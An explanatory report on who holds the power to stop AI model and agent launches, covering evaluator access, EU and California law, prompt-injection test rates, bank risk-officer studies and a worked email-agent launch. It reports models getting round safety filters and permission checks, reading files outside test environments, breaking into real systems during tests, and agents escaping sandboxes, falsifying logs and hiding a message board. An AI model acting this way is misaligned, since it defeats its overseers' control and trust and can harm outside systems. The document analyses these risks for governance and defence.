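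David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. His job gave him a close view of what the company tells the public about a model's safety. But a complaint about culture is hard to check, and OpenAI can cite the August pause to support its reply.

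Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, both companies had found that models far more powerful than their public ones were hard to contain or control. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

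"Many" could mean any number of employees, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Even if most of the staff agreed with them, the published rules would give their opinion no formal weight. Both companies let employees report suspected violations of the safety policy, and Anthropic must promptly notify its board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. But an employee who thinks the executives followed the policy and still made a dangerous choice has no violation to report. At Anthropic, that employee can comment on a draft Risk Report. Staff comments go to the chief executive and later to the board and the trust, though they usually reach the board after the decision.

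Anthropic's reply to Axios also points to a weakness in any power that covers only releases. A company could hold a model back from customers and still use it throughout its own research, where the model might damage systems or escape its restrictions. OpenAI's framework covers significant internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and requires protections during development for models at the Critical level. Anthropic may explain some decisions to use a powerful model internally only afterward, in its next Risk Report.

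### Outsiders with employee access

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised as a first step to give third-party evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six METR staff had such access and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

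OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each has agreed with OpenAI on the scope of its work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
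|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, much like employees | Within an agreed scope for each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

METR's staff have much of the access of a resident bank examiner but, unlike the examiner, they don't work for a regulator that can take enforcement action. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly describe outsiders as usually able to ask, warn or publish, but not to stop anything.

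Publication can still put pressure on a company. If METR publicly warned that a model was unsafe, an executive who released it would find it harder to explain the decision afterwards. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the report would raise the penalty for overriding the advice. This works only if the report comes out in time and contains convincing evidence.

In its first assessment under this arrangement, in November 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and said separately that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic could not suppress that criticism, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

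Anthropic's policy also provides for formal outside review of some Risk Reports. The review is required when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The trust can also request one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust consider the report, which would give the directors an independent opinion while they could still act on it.

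### AI laws and the release decision

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under EU law since August 2, 2025. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has decided that the systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to society, are acceptable. The company makes this decision itself. The code also asks it to divide responsibility for these risks. A board committee or another suitable body should oversee them, executives should be responsible for managing them, and an internal audit function or similar should check the process. At least one senior executive who does not also run research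 or product development should support and monitor risk management.

The last requirement addresses the conflict of interest that critics see when a CISO reports to someone with products to ship. It resembles the OCC's rule for bank risk executives. But the code doesn't give this executive the power to refuse a release, and it doesn't require the executive to be the CISO.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. The Irish directors may have formal authority to object to a release in Europe, but they probably depend on staff in California to tell them what the model can do, which would make their real authority doubtful.

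According to a summary by AESOP Academy (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a yearly framework on how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but the law lets the company choose who makes that decision. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow these procedures.

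The California law does require a company to follow what it has published. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a developer whose framework required the CISO's approval could be penalized for releasing a model without it. This gives companies a reason to keep such approvals out of the framework. Anthropic addresses the California requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's framework under the law mentions the chief executive's final say only by referring to an appendix in the Preparedness Framework. A court might have to decide whether violating the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework would violate the law.

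The California law also protects employees who assess the most serious risks from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. An employee in Robinson's position would therefore have some protection when warning the authorities about a dangerous model, but could not stop the company from releasing it.

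## Why is an AI agent hard to approve once and for all?

Most software behaves the same way until its developers change it, so a reviewer who approves one version knows roughly what customers will get. The email agent's behavior also depends on what strangers write to the customer, which model handles a request, and what the customer lets the agent access. The product team controls only some of this, and an approval can go out of date without anyone launching a new product.

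### What a reviewer has to examine

The reviewer starts with what the agent reads. The danger arises when an agent reads both private material, such as tax documents, and text that outsiders can write, such as incoming email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the company's pre-release tests of that model, treats any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. It also notes that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarizes it. An agent that reads only its own company's manuals would need far less testing.

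The reviewer next has to consider the agent's tools and permissions, which may let it do more than the product team's list of intended tools suggests. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to find out why a web page had a stray scrollbar. Willison left and came back to see the agent opening the page in Firefox, and later another page in Safari, although nobody had told it to use a browser. The agent could run commands on the computer, and a program that can run commands can start almost anything its user can. This did no harm, but a reviewer who had approved "reads code, runs commands" might not have expected the agent to open browsers.

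The firmest limits are therefore outside the agent. If the mail server blocks the agent from sending attachments, the agent can't send one even if a hostile message gets the model to try. Instructing the model not to send attachments is much weaker. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Very rarely, the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, but a popular agent produces so many responses that even a rate this low could mean many cases.

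The reviewer also has to sort the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them.

| Action | Can the customer undo it? | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Move a message to a folder | Yes | Keep a record of moves |
| Delete a message | Until the trash empties | Block permanent deletion |
| Create a forwarding rule | The rule, but not the messages already forwarded | Ask the customer first |
| Send an attachment | No | Ask first, or remove the tool |

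The forwarding rule could send out documents for months before the customer notices it. The risk is easy to misjudge because the rule looks like a setting that the customer can switch off.

Logs should record what the agent read, which tools it used, what it sent and which model answered. If they omit the text the agent read, an investigator can see that the tax documents were sent but not which message caused it. A log this detailed also contains a second copy of the customer's private mail, so the reviewer has to ask who can open it and when the company deletes it.

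Finally, someone has to be able to switch the agent off. Closing the chat window may not be enough if the agent has scheduled tasks or started helpers, so the switch should cut off its access to the mailbox. The reviewer can test this by stopping the agent halfway through a job and checking what it can still do. ISACA's poll suggests that many organizations haven't tried this.

### Attack rates

A reviewer can usually confirm that a programmer has fixed an ordinary fault, but testing an agent against prompt injection produces a percentage that depends heavily on the test. Anthropic published the following results for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In the computer-use test, the agent operated a screen by clicking and typing. The safeguards include probes, which check material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous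 actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Scenarios and attempts at each | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 110, 10 attempts | 2.64% (10 scenarios) | 0% (none) |
| Computer use | 14, 200 attempts | 0.07% (2 scenarios) | 0.07% (2 scenarios) |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40, 200 attempts | 9.26% (31 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 scenarios) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40, 200 attempts | 56.87% (38 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 scenarios) |

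The browser and computer-use results are good. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Opus 4.5, it reported that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time in browser tests, even with improved safeguards. The tests differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. On a shared benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with some filters on, and Anthropic wasn't sure what protections the others had.

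In the coding tests, the attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that learns from its failures, then trained a stronger one for longer on more varied attacks. Against the same model, Anthropic's Opus 5 without safeguards, and the same 40 scenarios, the first attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the second in 90.93%. A company that approved a coding agent based on the first figure would have been relying on the attacker's lack of skill. However, both attackers trained on the test scenarios themselves, which real attackers usually can't do.

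Changing the selection of attacks also changes the score. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, the same model's rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic required its filters to stay on during testing. A company that required a rate below 3% would have approved Opus 5 on the first test and rejected it on the second.

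Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure would have reached 86% after ten attempts. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, a difference that the average doesn't show.

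Even the browser test's 0% result doesn't rule out successful attacks. The test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are not really independent. If all 1,100 were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, at 95% confidence. Counting only the 110 scenarios, it could be as high as 2.7%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so someone working directly on Fable 5.1 might find better ones.

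### One percent of 10,000 hostile pages

Suppose an agent resists 99% of attacks and has 1,000 customers, each of whom sends it to ten hostile pages a year. It will visit 10,000 hostile pages in a year, and about 100 of them will hijack it. If each page has the same independent chance of succeeding, the number of hijackings will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Each customer has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one hijacking during the year, so about 96 of the 1,000 customers will have at least one.

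That calculation assumes the successes are spread evenly, and they probably aren't. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the 29 successful attempts fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, they would have fallen in about 26. An average of 1% could mean that one attack in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who found the one that works would put it on every page, and the agent would follow it on all 10,000.

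Whether 100 hijackings a year are acceptable depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent can send attachments without asking and each hijacking costs $5,000, for a total of $500,000. If it has to ask customers first and they catch nine out of ten bad requests, the expected loss falls to $50,000. If the agent can't send anything, it might do little worse than write a misleading summary. A company therefore can't sensibly set one acceptable hijacking rate for all its agents.

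A strict pass mark is also hard to check. If the company will accept only one hijacking in 10,000 hostile pages, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that the agent meets that limit. That is about 27 times as many attempts as in Anthropic's browser test.

Anthropic doesn't say what rate of successful prompt injection would have held up the launch of Fable 5.1. It does say that its staff checked the successful browser attacks and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. This is useful because a percentage counts a trivial nuisance the same as a stolen tax return. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews these documents at length, makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's thresholds for catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression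 whether the model has crossed a line, but that most of the resulting decisions are good.

### Changes that void an approval

A newer or more capable model isn't always harder to hijack. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, and 6.04% of the time against Fable 5. A company that switched from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5 for a more capable agent would have raised that rate more than twentyfold, although the best safeguards brought both rates close to zero. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, also found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticized Anthropic for disclosing such declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

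The named model isn't always the one that answers a request. Fable's safeguards automatically send many requests about cybersecurity or biology to older models, so that users can't get dangerous help from the newest one. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Of the attacks on those requests, 9.77% succeeded, compared with none on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, rerouted sessions made up about 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 successes, which implies that roughly 12% of rerouted attempts succeeded, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

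The comparison is imperfect because the requests that trigger the filter differ from the others. Rerouting also made no noticeable difference on Gray Swan's benchmark. Still, a safeguard against one danger seems to have left the agent more open to another, and a reviewer who tested only the new model would have missed this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November version still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 in most applications. Companies that build their own products on the model must set up the rerouting themselves, so two agents built on Fable 5.2 may behave differently.

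Settings can matter as much as the model. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting and 3.57% when it didn't. An engineer might switch the reasoning off to make the agent faster. Even specialists have tested the wrong configuration by mistake, so a product team can surely ship one. Gray Swan's "without thinking" results for earlier system cards came from models that were thinking, because Anthropic had changed a default so that its latest models reasoned unless told otherwise.

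Each new tool gives an agent more ways to combine its tools. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. A tool that reads files and a tool that posts to a website may each look harmless, but together they can publish the files. The customer can also expand what the agent is allowed to do, for example by clicking "always allow" on a confirmation request, and this won't trigger any release process at the company.

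A new model can also bring new contract terms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* examines Anthropic's decision to keep data from these models for safety monitoring. Anthropic says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, logs every time a person looks at it and does not train new models on it. For Fable 5.2, 30 days is still the default, though some business customers can avoid it. If the maker of the email agent had promised its customers that no supplier would store their messages, switching models could break that promise even if the new model were perfectly secure.

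Testing one model can reveal a fault in another that customers already have. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that the model had exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The partner investigated and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Anyone who had already approved an agent built on Fable 5 would have had reason to review it again, even though the agent hadn't changed.

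Testers can easily repeat automated attacks after each change to an agent. They would need about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the attacks' success rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. That is too many for a human reviewer, but a machine can manage it. A person still has to work out how a new pair of tools could harm a customer.

### Three launches that security shaped

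Microsoft delayed Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search them later. Recall collects the kind of private data that makes agents dangerous, though it isn't an agent itself because it takes no actions. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella had told employees to put security above new features. Outside researchers soon showed that malware on the computer could read the stored text. On June 7, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, Microsoft said it would encrypt the data better and leave Recall off by default.

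Six days later, Microsoft cancelled the broad preview planned for June 18 and said it would give Recall first to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. The volunteers got it in November, and Microsoft began releasing it generally in April 2025. In the meantime, by Microsoft's account, an internal security team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and an outside firm did its own review. Pavan Davuluri, who ran Windows, signed the June announcement, but Microsoft didn't disclose who had ordered the delay. It also never explained whether its compulsory security process had missed the original problem or someone had accepted it. The delay came after public criticism, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft's security team could have stopped the launch without that criticism.

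When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, its CISO warned that prompt injection was unsolved. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI offered the agent as a preview to paying customers. The agent couldn't download files, install browser extensions or reach other programs on the computer, and it paused on sensitive sites such as banks so that the user could watch. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. OpenAI has not said publicly who approved the launch or whether anyone asked for a delay.

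Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-class model and gave only a handful of organizations access. Less than three months later, in June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology.

The US government then imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a way for users to get round a model's restrictions, and customers lost access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on July 1 that Fable 5 had returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions that the company restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations after the government approved. This is the only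 stop in these three cases where the public record clearly shows who had the power to impose it, and that power lay with the government rather than anyone at the company.

Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement who chose this split, although its policy gives such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

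A split like this protects the public from the model's users, but it does little to protect a user whose agent reads a message that a stranger planted. The email agent's maker would still have to decide what Fable 5.2 may do with tax documents.

### Harm before the launch review

An agent can act on the outside world while the company is still testing it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

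In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A security team with an absolute veto over launches could not have prevented any of this, because nobody was proposing a launch. The decision that mattered was whether to connect a test to the internet, and in many companies an engineer could make that decision alone. Anthropic does review models before staff start using them, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers that review, the monitoring of internal use, and the isolation of models during training and testing. But isolation works only if someone has configured it correctly, and telling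 a model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it.

Anthropic's own evaluations didn't catch the security-test incidents either. Anthropic credits external evaluators with finding them, as well as the milder case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehavior from very low to low.

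Cutting off the internet can make a test less reliable, because an agent may behave differently on live web pages than on saved copies. The email agent is easier to test. The reviewer would learn most of what they need to know from a test mailbox with invented tax documents, on a server that can't deliver mail outside the company. If the reviewer used a copy of a real customer's mailbox and a working mail server, the test itself could leak the customer's data.

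### How firms that buy agents approve them

Companies that buy agents also have to approve them, usually with less information than the developer has. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, based on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations. Several of the organizations still put AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programs. Some teams stop seeking approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. One executive considered unapproved AI a problem ten times as large as unapproved software had been. AWS sells AI services and gains when customers approve them quickly, but EY's poll of technology companies also found that unapproved AI projects were common.

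Some buyers sort projects by risk so that minor ones don't wait behind dangerous ones. At the Brazilian bank Bradesco, Rafael Cavalcanti built a decision tree based on whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each of the eight possible combinations has a risk level and a set of controls, so a team can learn its project's risk level in minutes. For an email agent, though, the bank would also need to ask whether strangers can write text that the agent reads and whether the agent can do anything irreversible. An agent that reads public web pages and pays invoices might use hardly any personal data and still be very dangerous.

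AWS advises requiring human approval for each of an agent's actions at first, giving the agent more freedom as it proves reliable, and keeping the option to take that freedom back. It compares this to a new employee's probation. Probation works for catching mistakes that turn up in ordinary use, but it is a weaker test for prompt injection, since an agent can work flawlessly for six months only because nobody has attacked it. A buyer would learn more by occasionally planting hostile messages to test the agent.

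Human approval also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose the agent asks an employee for confirmation 50 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is caused by an attacker. The employee will approve harmless requests for about 200 days, on average, before a malicious one arrives, and by then may well be clicking without reading. A buyer would do better to require confirmation only for irreversible actions.

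Retesting seems to be less settled than first approval. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, Murphy (2026) asked seven technology leaders about their challenges for 2027, which included changing models and agents' permissions. A sample of seven is too small to show how many companies retest, but frequent releases make retesting difficult. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. A buyer that started a month-long review of Fable 5.1 on its release day would have finished 39 days before Fable 5.2 came out.

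## What would give a stop power over AI agents real force?

An agent can become dangerous after a company has approved it, for instance when its supplier changes the model, so the power to stop it has to work after launch as well as before. Recent proposals set out who should hold that power, but they are largely untested. The closest evidence on whether the holder's independence helps comes from banks, where researchers have compared the standing of risk officers with how well their banks performed in a crisis.

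### Who decides

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company that builds or uses advanced AI to say publicly who can stop it. They accept an answer only if it identifies a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop can say so.

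If the maker of the email agent announced that "security reviews every launch", it would meet none of the four requirements. It would meet them all if it named its CISO, said that the CISO had been able to hold agent launches since 1 March, and reported that reviewers had challenged 12 of 40 launches, changed nine and held one. These requirements make it hard for a company to rely on a vague policy, but they don't show whether the named person has enough staff to find faults serious enough to stop a launch.

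The right person to name depends on the decision. Wang would leave the release of a model to its developer and the agent's actions to the company that deploys it. Suppose an agent is about to send a contract to an outside law firm. The developer can't know whether the client has approved that firm, or whether the email address is the firm's or someone's personal one, but the company using the agent can find out. When an action involves both a dangerous capability and a local consequence, Wang wants the developer and the company to agree before the agent acts.

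One objection is that some companies will use this authority badly. Wang answers that developers can set minimum safeguards for everyone and let each customer decide the rest. That seems reasonable for a bank, but a small firm with no security staff would in practice rely on the minimum. Wang also favours a system that attaches the approval and the evidence to each action, and acknowledges being closer to that design than to the alternatives.

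Developers must also decide whether their own staff may use a new model before customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluator Apollo Research, proposes two bodies to control this internal use. An internal deployment team would test each highly advanced model, restrict access to it and report the results. An overseeing board would then decide whether staff may use the model, who may use it and for what. The board could audit permissions, ask for outside assessments and rely on software that automatically locks out anyone who breaks the rules. Its members could be independent experts or, for models that threaten national security, government officials.

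With the work split this way, the testers don't have to win an argument with colleagues who want the model. The board would still get most of its facts from company employees, so its right to call in outsiders matters. Stix and colleagues warn in a footnote that an outside board is only as strong as its protection against people who could disband or overrule it. They point to OpenAI's former board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back within days, and most of the directors left.

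### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* that Microsoft's chief executive wanted companies to treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Nadella argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft's draft code of conduct and Anthropic's published rules both forbid models to resist being shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of that rule but point out that it doesn't settle who has the authority to shut a model down, or who is accountable for failing to do so.

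A person may also be too slow to stop an agent. Suppose a hijacked agent sends one email a second, and the authorized person takes ten minutes to notice, log in and stop it. By then the agent has sent 600 emails, or 50 if the mail server allows only five a minute. The human stop therefore needs automatic limits to reduce the damage until someone acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat letting a system run faster than people can respond as an irreversible decision, which two people must approve in advance.

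Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause trouble. An agent moving a customer's appointments might have deleted the old entries but not yet created the new ones. The company has to decide beforehand whether a stopped agent freezes the job, finishes the current step or undoes its work. It should also check that the agent waits for an answer when it asks for approval. Wang notes that some systems hold an action until a reviewer answers, while in others the review is only advisory.

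People can use a stop switch only if they realize they need it. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this from a United Nations panel's account, which also describes the agents falsifying their own activity logs. OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A company should therefore rely on logs that come from the system that monitors the agent and that the agent cannot edit.

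Some agents also keep running after they are no longer needed. An employee might set one up to forward invoices during a merger, then change jobs and leave it running. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had found unapproved agents running, but warn that the figure is rough and that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

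A voluntary register won't catch teams that avoid review. The company could instead have its login system refuse unregistered agents, so that they couldn't open a mailbox, for example. This works best if registering a harmless agent takes minutes, since a team that has to wait a month will probably lend the agent an employee's password.

### Evidence from bank risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer is in a similar position to a CISO. Traders and executives earn bonuses for taking risks that pay off quickly, and the risk officer is supposed to restrain them.

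In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli scored the risk management of 72 listed US bank holding companies for every year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and met more often than average.

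The main outcome was how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which averaged 4.7%. When a bank's own score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the fall in the following year was about 13% smaller, or roughly 4.1%. The effect was smaller, about 5%, when comparing different banks. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

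A bank might become more cautious and promote its risk officer at the same time, which could make the promotion look like the cause of the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by predicting each bank's score from earlier changes at other banks of similar size, and the pattern remained. They conclude that a change in the bank's attitude to risk can't be the whole explanation, but admit that its effect is very difficult to separate from that of the promotion.

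The study offers less evidence about the power to refuse, because the score doesn't record whether the risk officer could block a trade or whom the officer reported to. Banks had to publish the officer's pay only if it was among the top five, which happened in about a fifth of the observations, so the researchers used stand-in figures for the rest. After the researchers adjusted more fully for bank size, high scores were no longer linked to holding fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the heart of the crisis. That link would have been the best sign that risk officers kept banks out of a particular dangerous business.

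Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked at reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Their full sample has 372 US banks, but they found reporting lines for only 85 of the larger ones. The table compares banks whose risk officer reported to the board or the chief executive with the rest of the 85, after adjusting for size, capital and other differences.

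| Risk officer reports to | Banks | Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | 7 | 24 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| Chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 17 points lower |

These differences are very large, but they are based on only 13 banks. The effect of reporting to the board plausibly ranges from about 7 to 41 points, and the effect of reporting to the chief executive from almost nothing to a 55-point loss. If one of the six banks in the second row had done 60 points better, their average would have risen by ten points. Aebi and colleagues also could not reliably rule out other differences between the banks, and they warn that a strong risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal years.

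Still, the result weakens the case for having CISOs report to the chief executive, because that was the worse arrangement for risk officers here. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive pursuing growth may neglect the risk officer's concerns. Giving the officer a seat among the top executives made no clear difference. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met about seven times a year or more, which fits the idea that an unused safeguard has little value.

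Software companies face a similar conflict of interest. A product executive who is paid for launches resembles a trader who is paid for this year's profits, and in both cases the harm may come later. The measurements are harder to apply to software. Share prices reflect a bank's losses every day, whereas a software company may never discover a breach, which also weakens studies of CISOs. Bank risk officers also have the backing of government supervisors, and a bank can reduce a risky holding gradually, while a launch is often a single decision. Both studies measured results for the bank and its shareholders, not for its customers.

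### One launch from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to offer the email agent to 200,000 customers. Eight weeks before launch, the CISO and the product head agree in writing on what the agent must do to pass. Testers will plant 300 hostile messages in a mailbox of invented documents, and none may get the agent to release private material without the customer's approval. If all 300 attacks fail and the attempts are independent, the success rate for such attacks is probably below 1%. The off switch must also end the agent's access to the mailbox within a minute. Because both sign before the tests, neither can easily change the pass mark afterwards.

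Two weeks before launch, nine of the 300 messages get the agent to send an attachment. The reviewer imposes a hold. The product head objects that the testers know more about the agent than a real attacker would, and the reviewer replies that an attacker can sign up as a customer and learn the same things. Both arguments go into the record.

The company's rules give the CISO and the product head two days to settle the dispute. They agree to remove the attachment tool. The testers try again, and four messages still get the agent to quote private text in a reply, so the CISO keeps the hold. The dispute then goes to the chief operating officer, who answers for both late launches and breaches and has five days to decide. If the deadline passes without a decision, the hold stands, because otherwise the product head could win by delaying the decision.

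On the fifth day, the chief operating officer overrides the hold in writing, but only to let 2,000 customers use the agent, without attachments, for 30 days. In the override, the officer describes the remaining fault, includes the CISO's objection and explains why the company is going ahead.

Suppose one customer in 100 receives a hostile message each month, and these messages are as effective on average as the testers' were. The full launch as first planned would bring 2,000 hostile messages and about 60 leaks in the first month. Removing attachments would cut the number of leaks to about 27. The limited release would bring 20 hostile messages and about a 23% chance of any leak. An attacker who found one message that always worked could cause many more leaks, so the company also needs a way to withdraw the agent quickly.

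The stop rule sets its trigger before the launch. Each week, testers plant 100 new attack messages, and if five or more succeed, the security engineer on duty switches the agent off without asking anyone. A confirmed leak from a real customer also triggers a shutdown. If the agent's true failure rate stays at 1.3%, the test will raise a false alarm about once in 90 weeks. If the rate rises to 8%, each test has about a 90% chance of catching it.

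In the second week, the supplier changes the model and seven messages succeed. The engineer withdraws the agent that morning. The product team adds a filter, the testers get one success in 300 attempts, and the chief operating officer signs a new override to restore the limited release.

| When | Who acts | Decision | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before launch | CISO and product head | Set the pass conditions | Tests, pass marks and signatures |
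| 14 days before | Security reviewer | Holds the launch | 9 successes in 300; the objection and the reply |
| 12 days before | CISO and product head | Remove attachments; CISO keeps the hold | 4 successes in 300 after the change |
| 7 days before | Chief operating officer | Overrides the hold for 2,000 customers | Remaining fault, CISO's objection, reasons, 30-day expiry |
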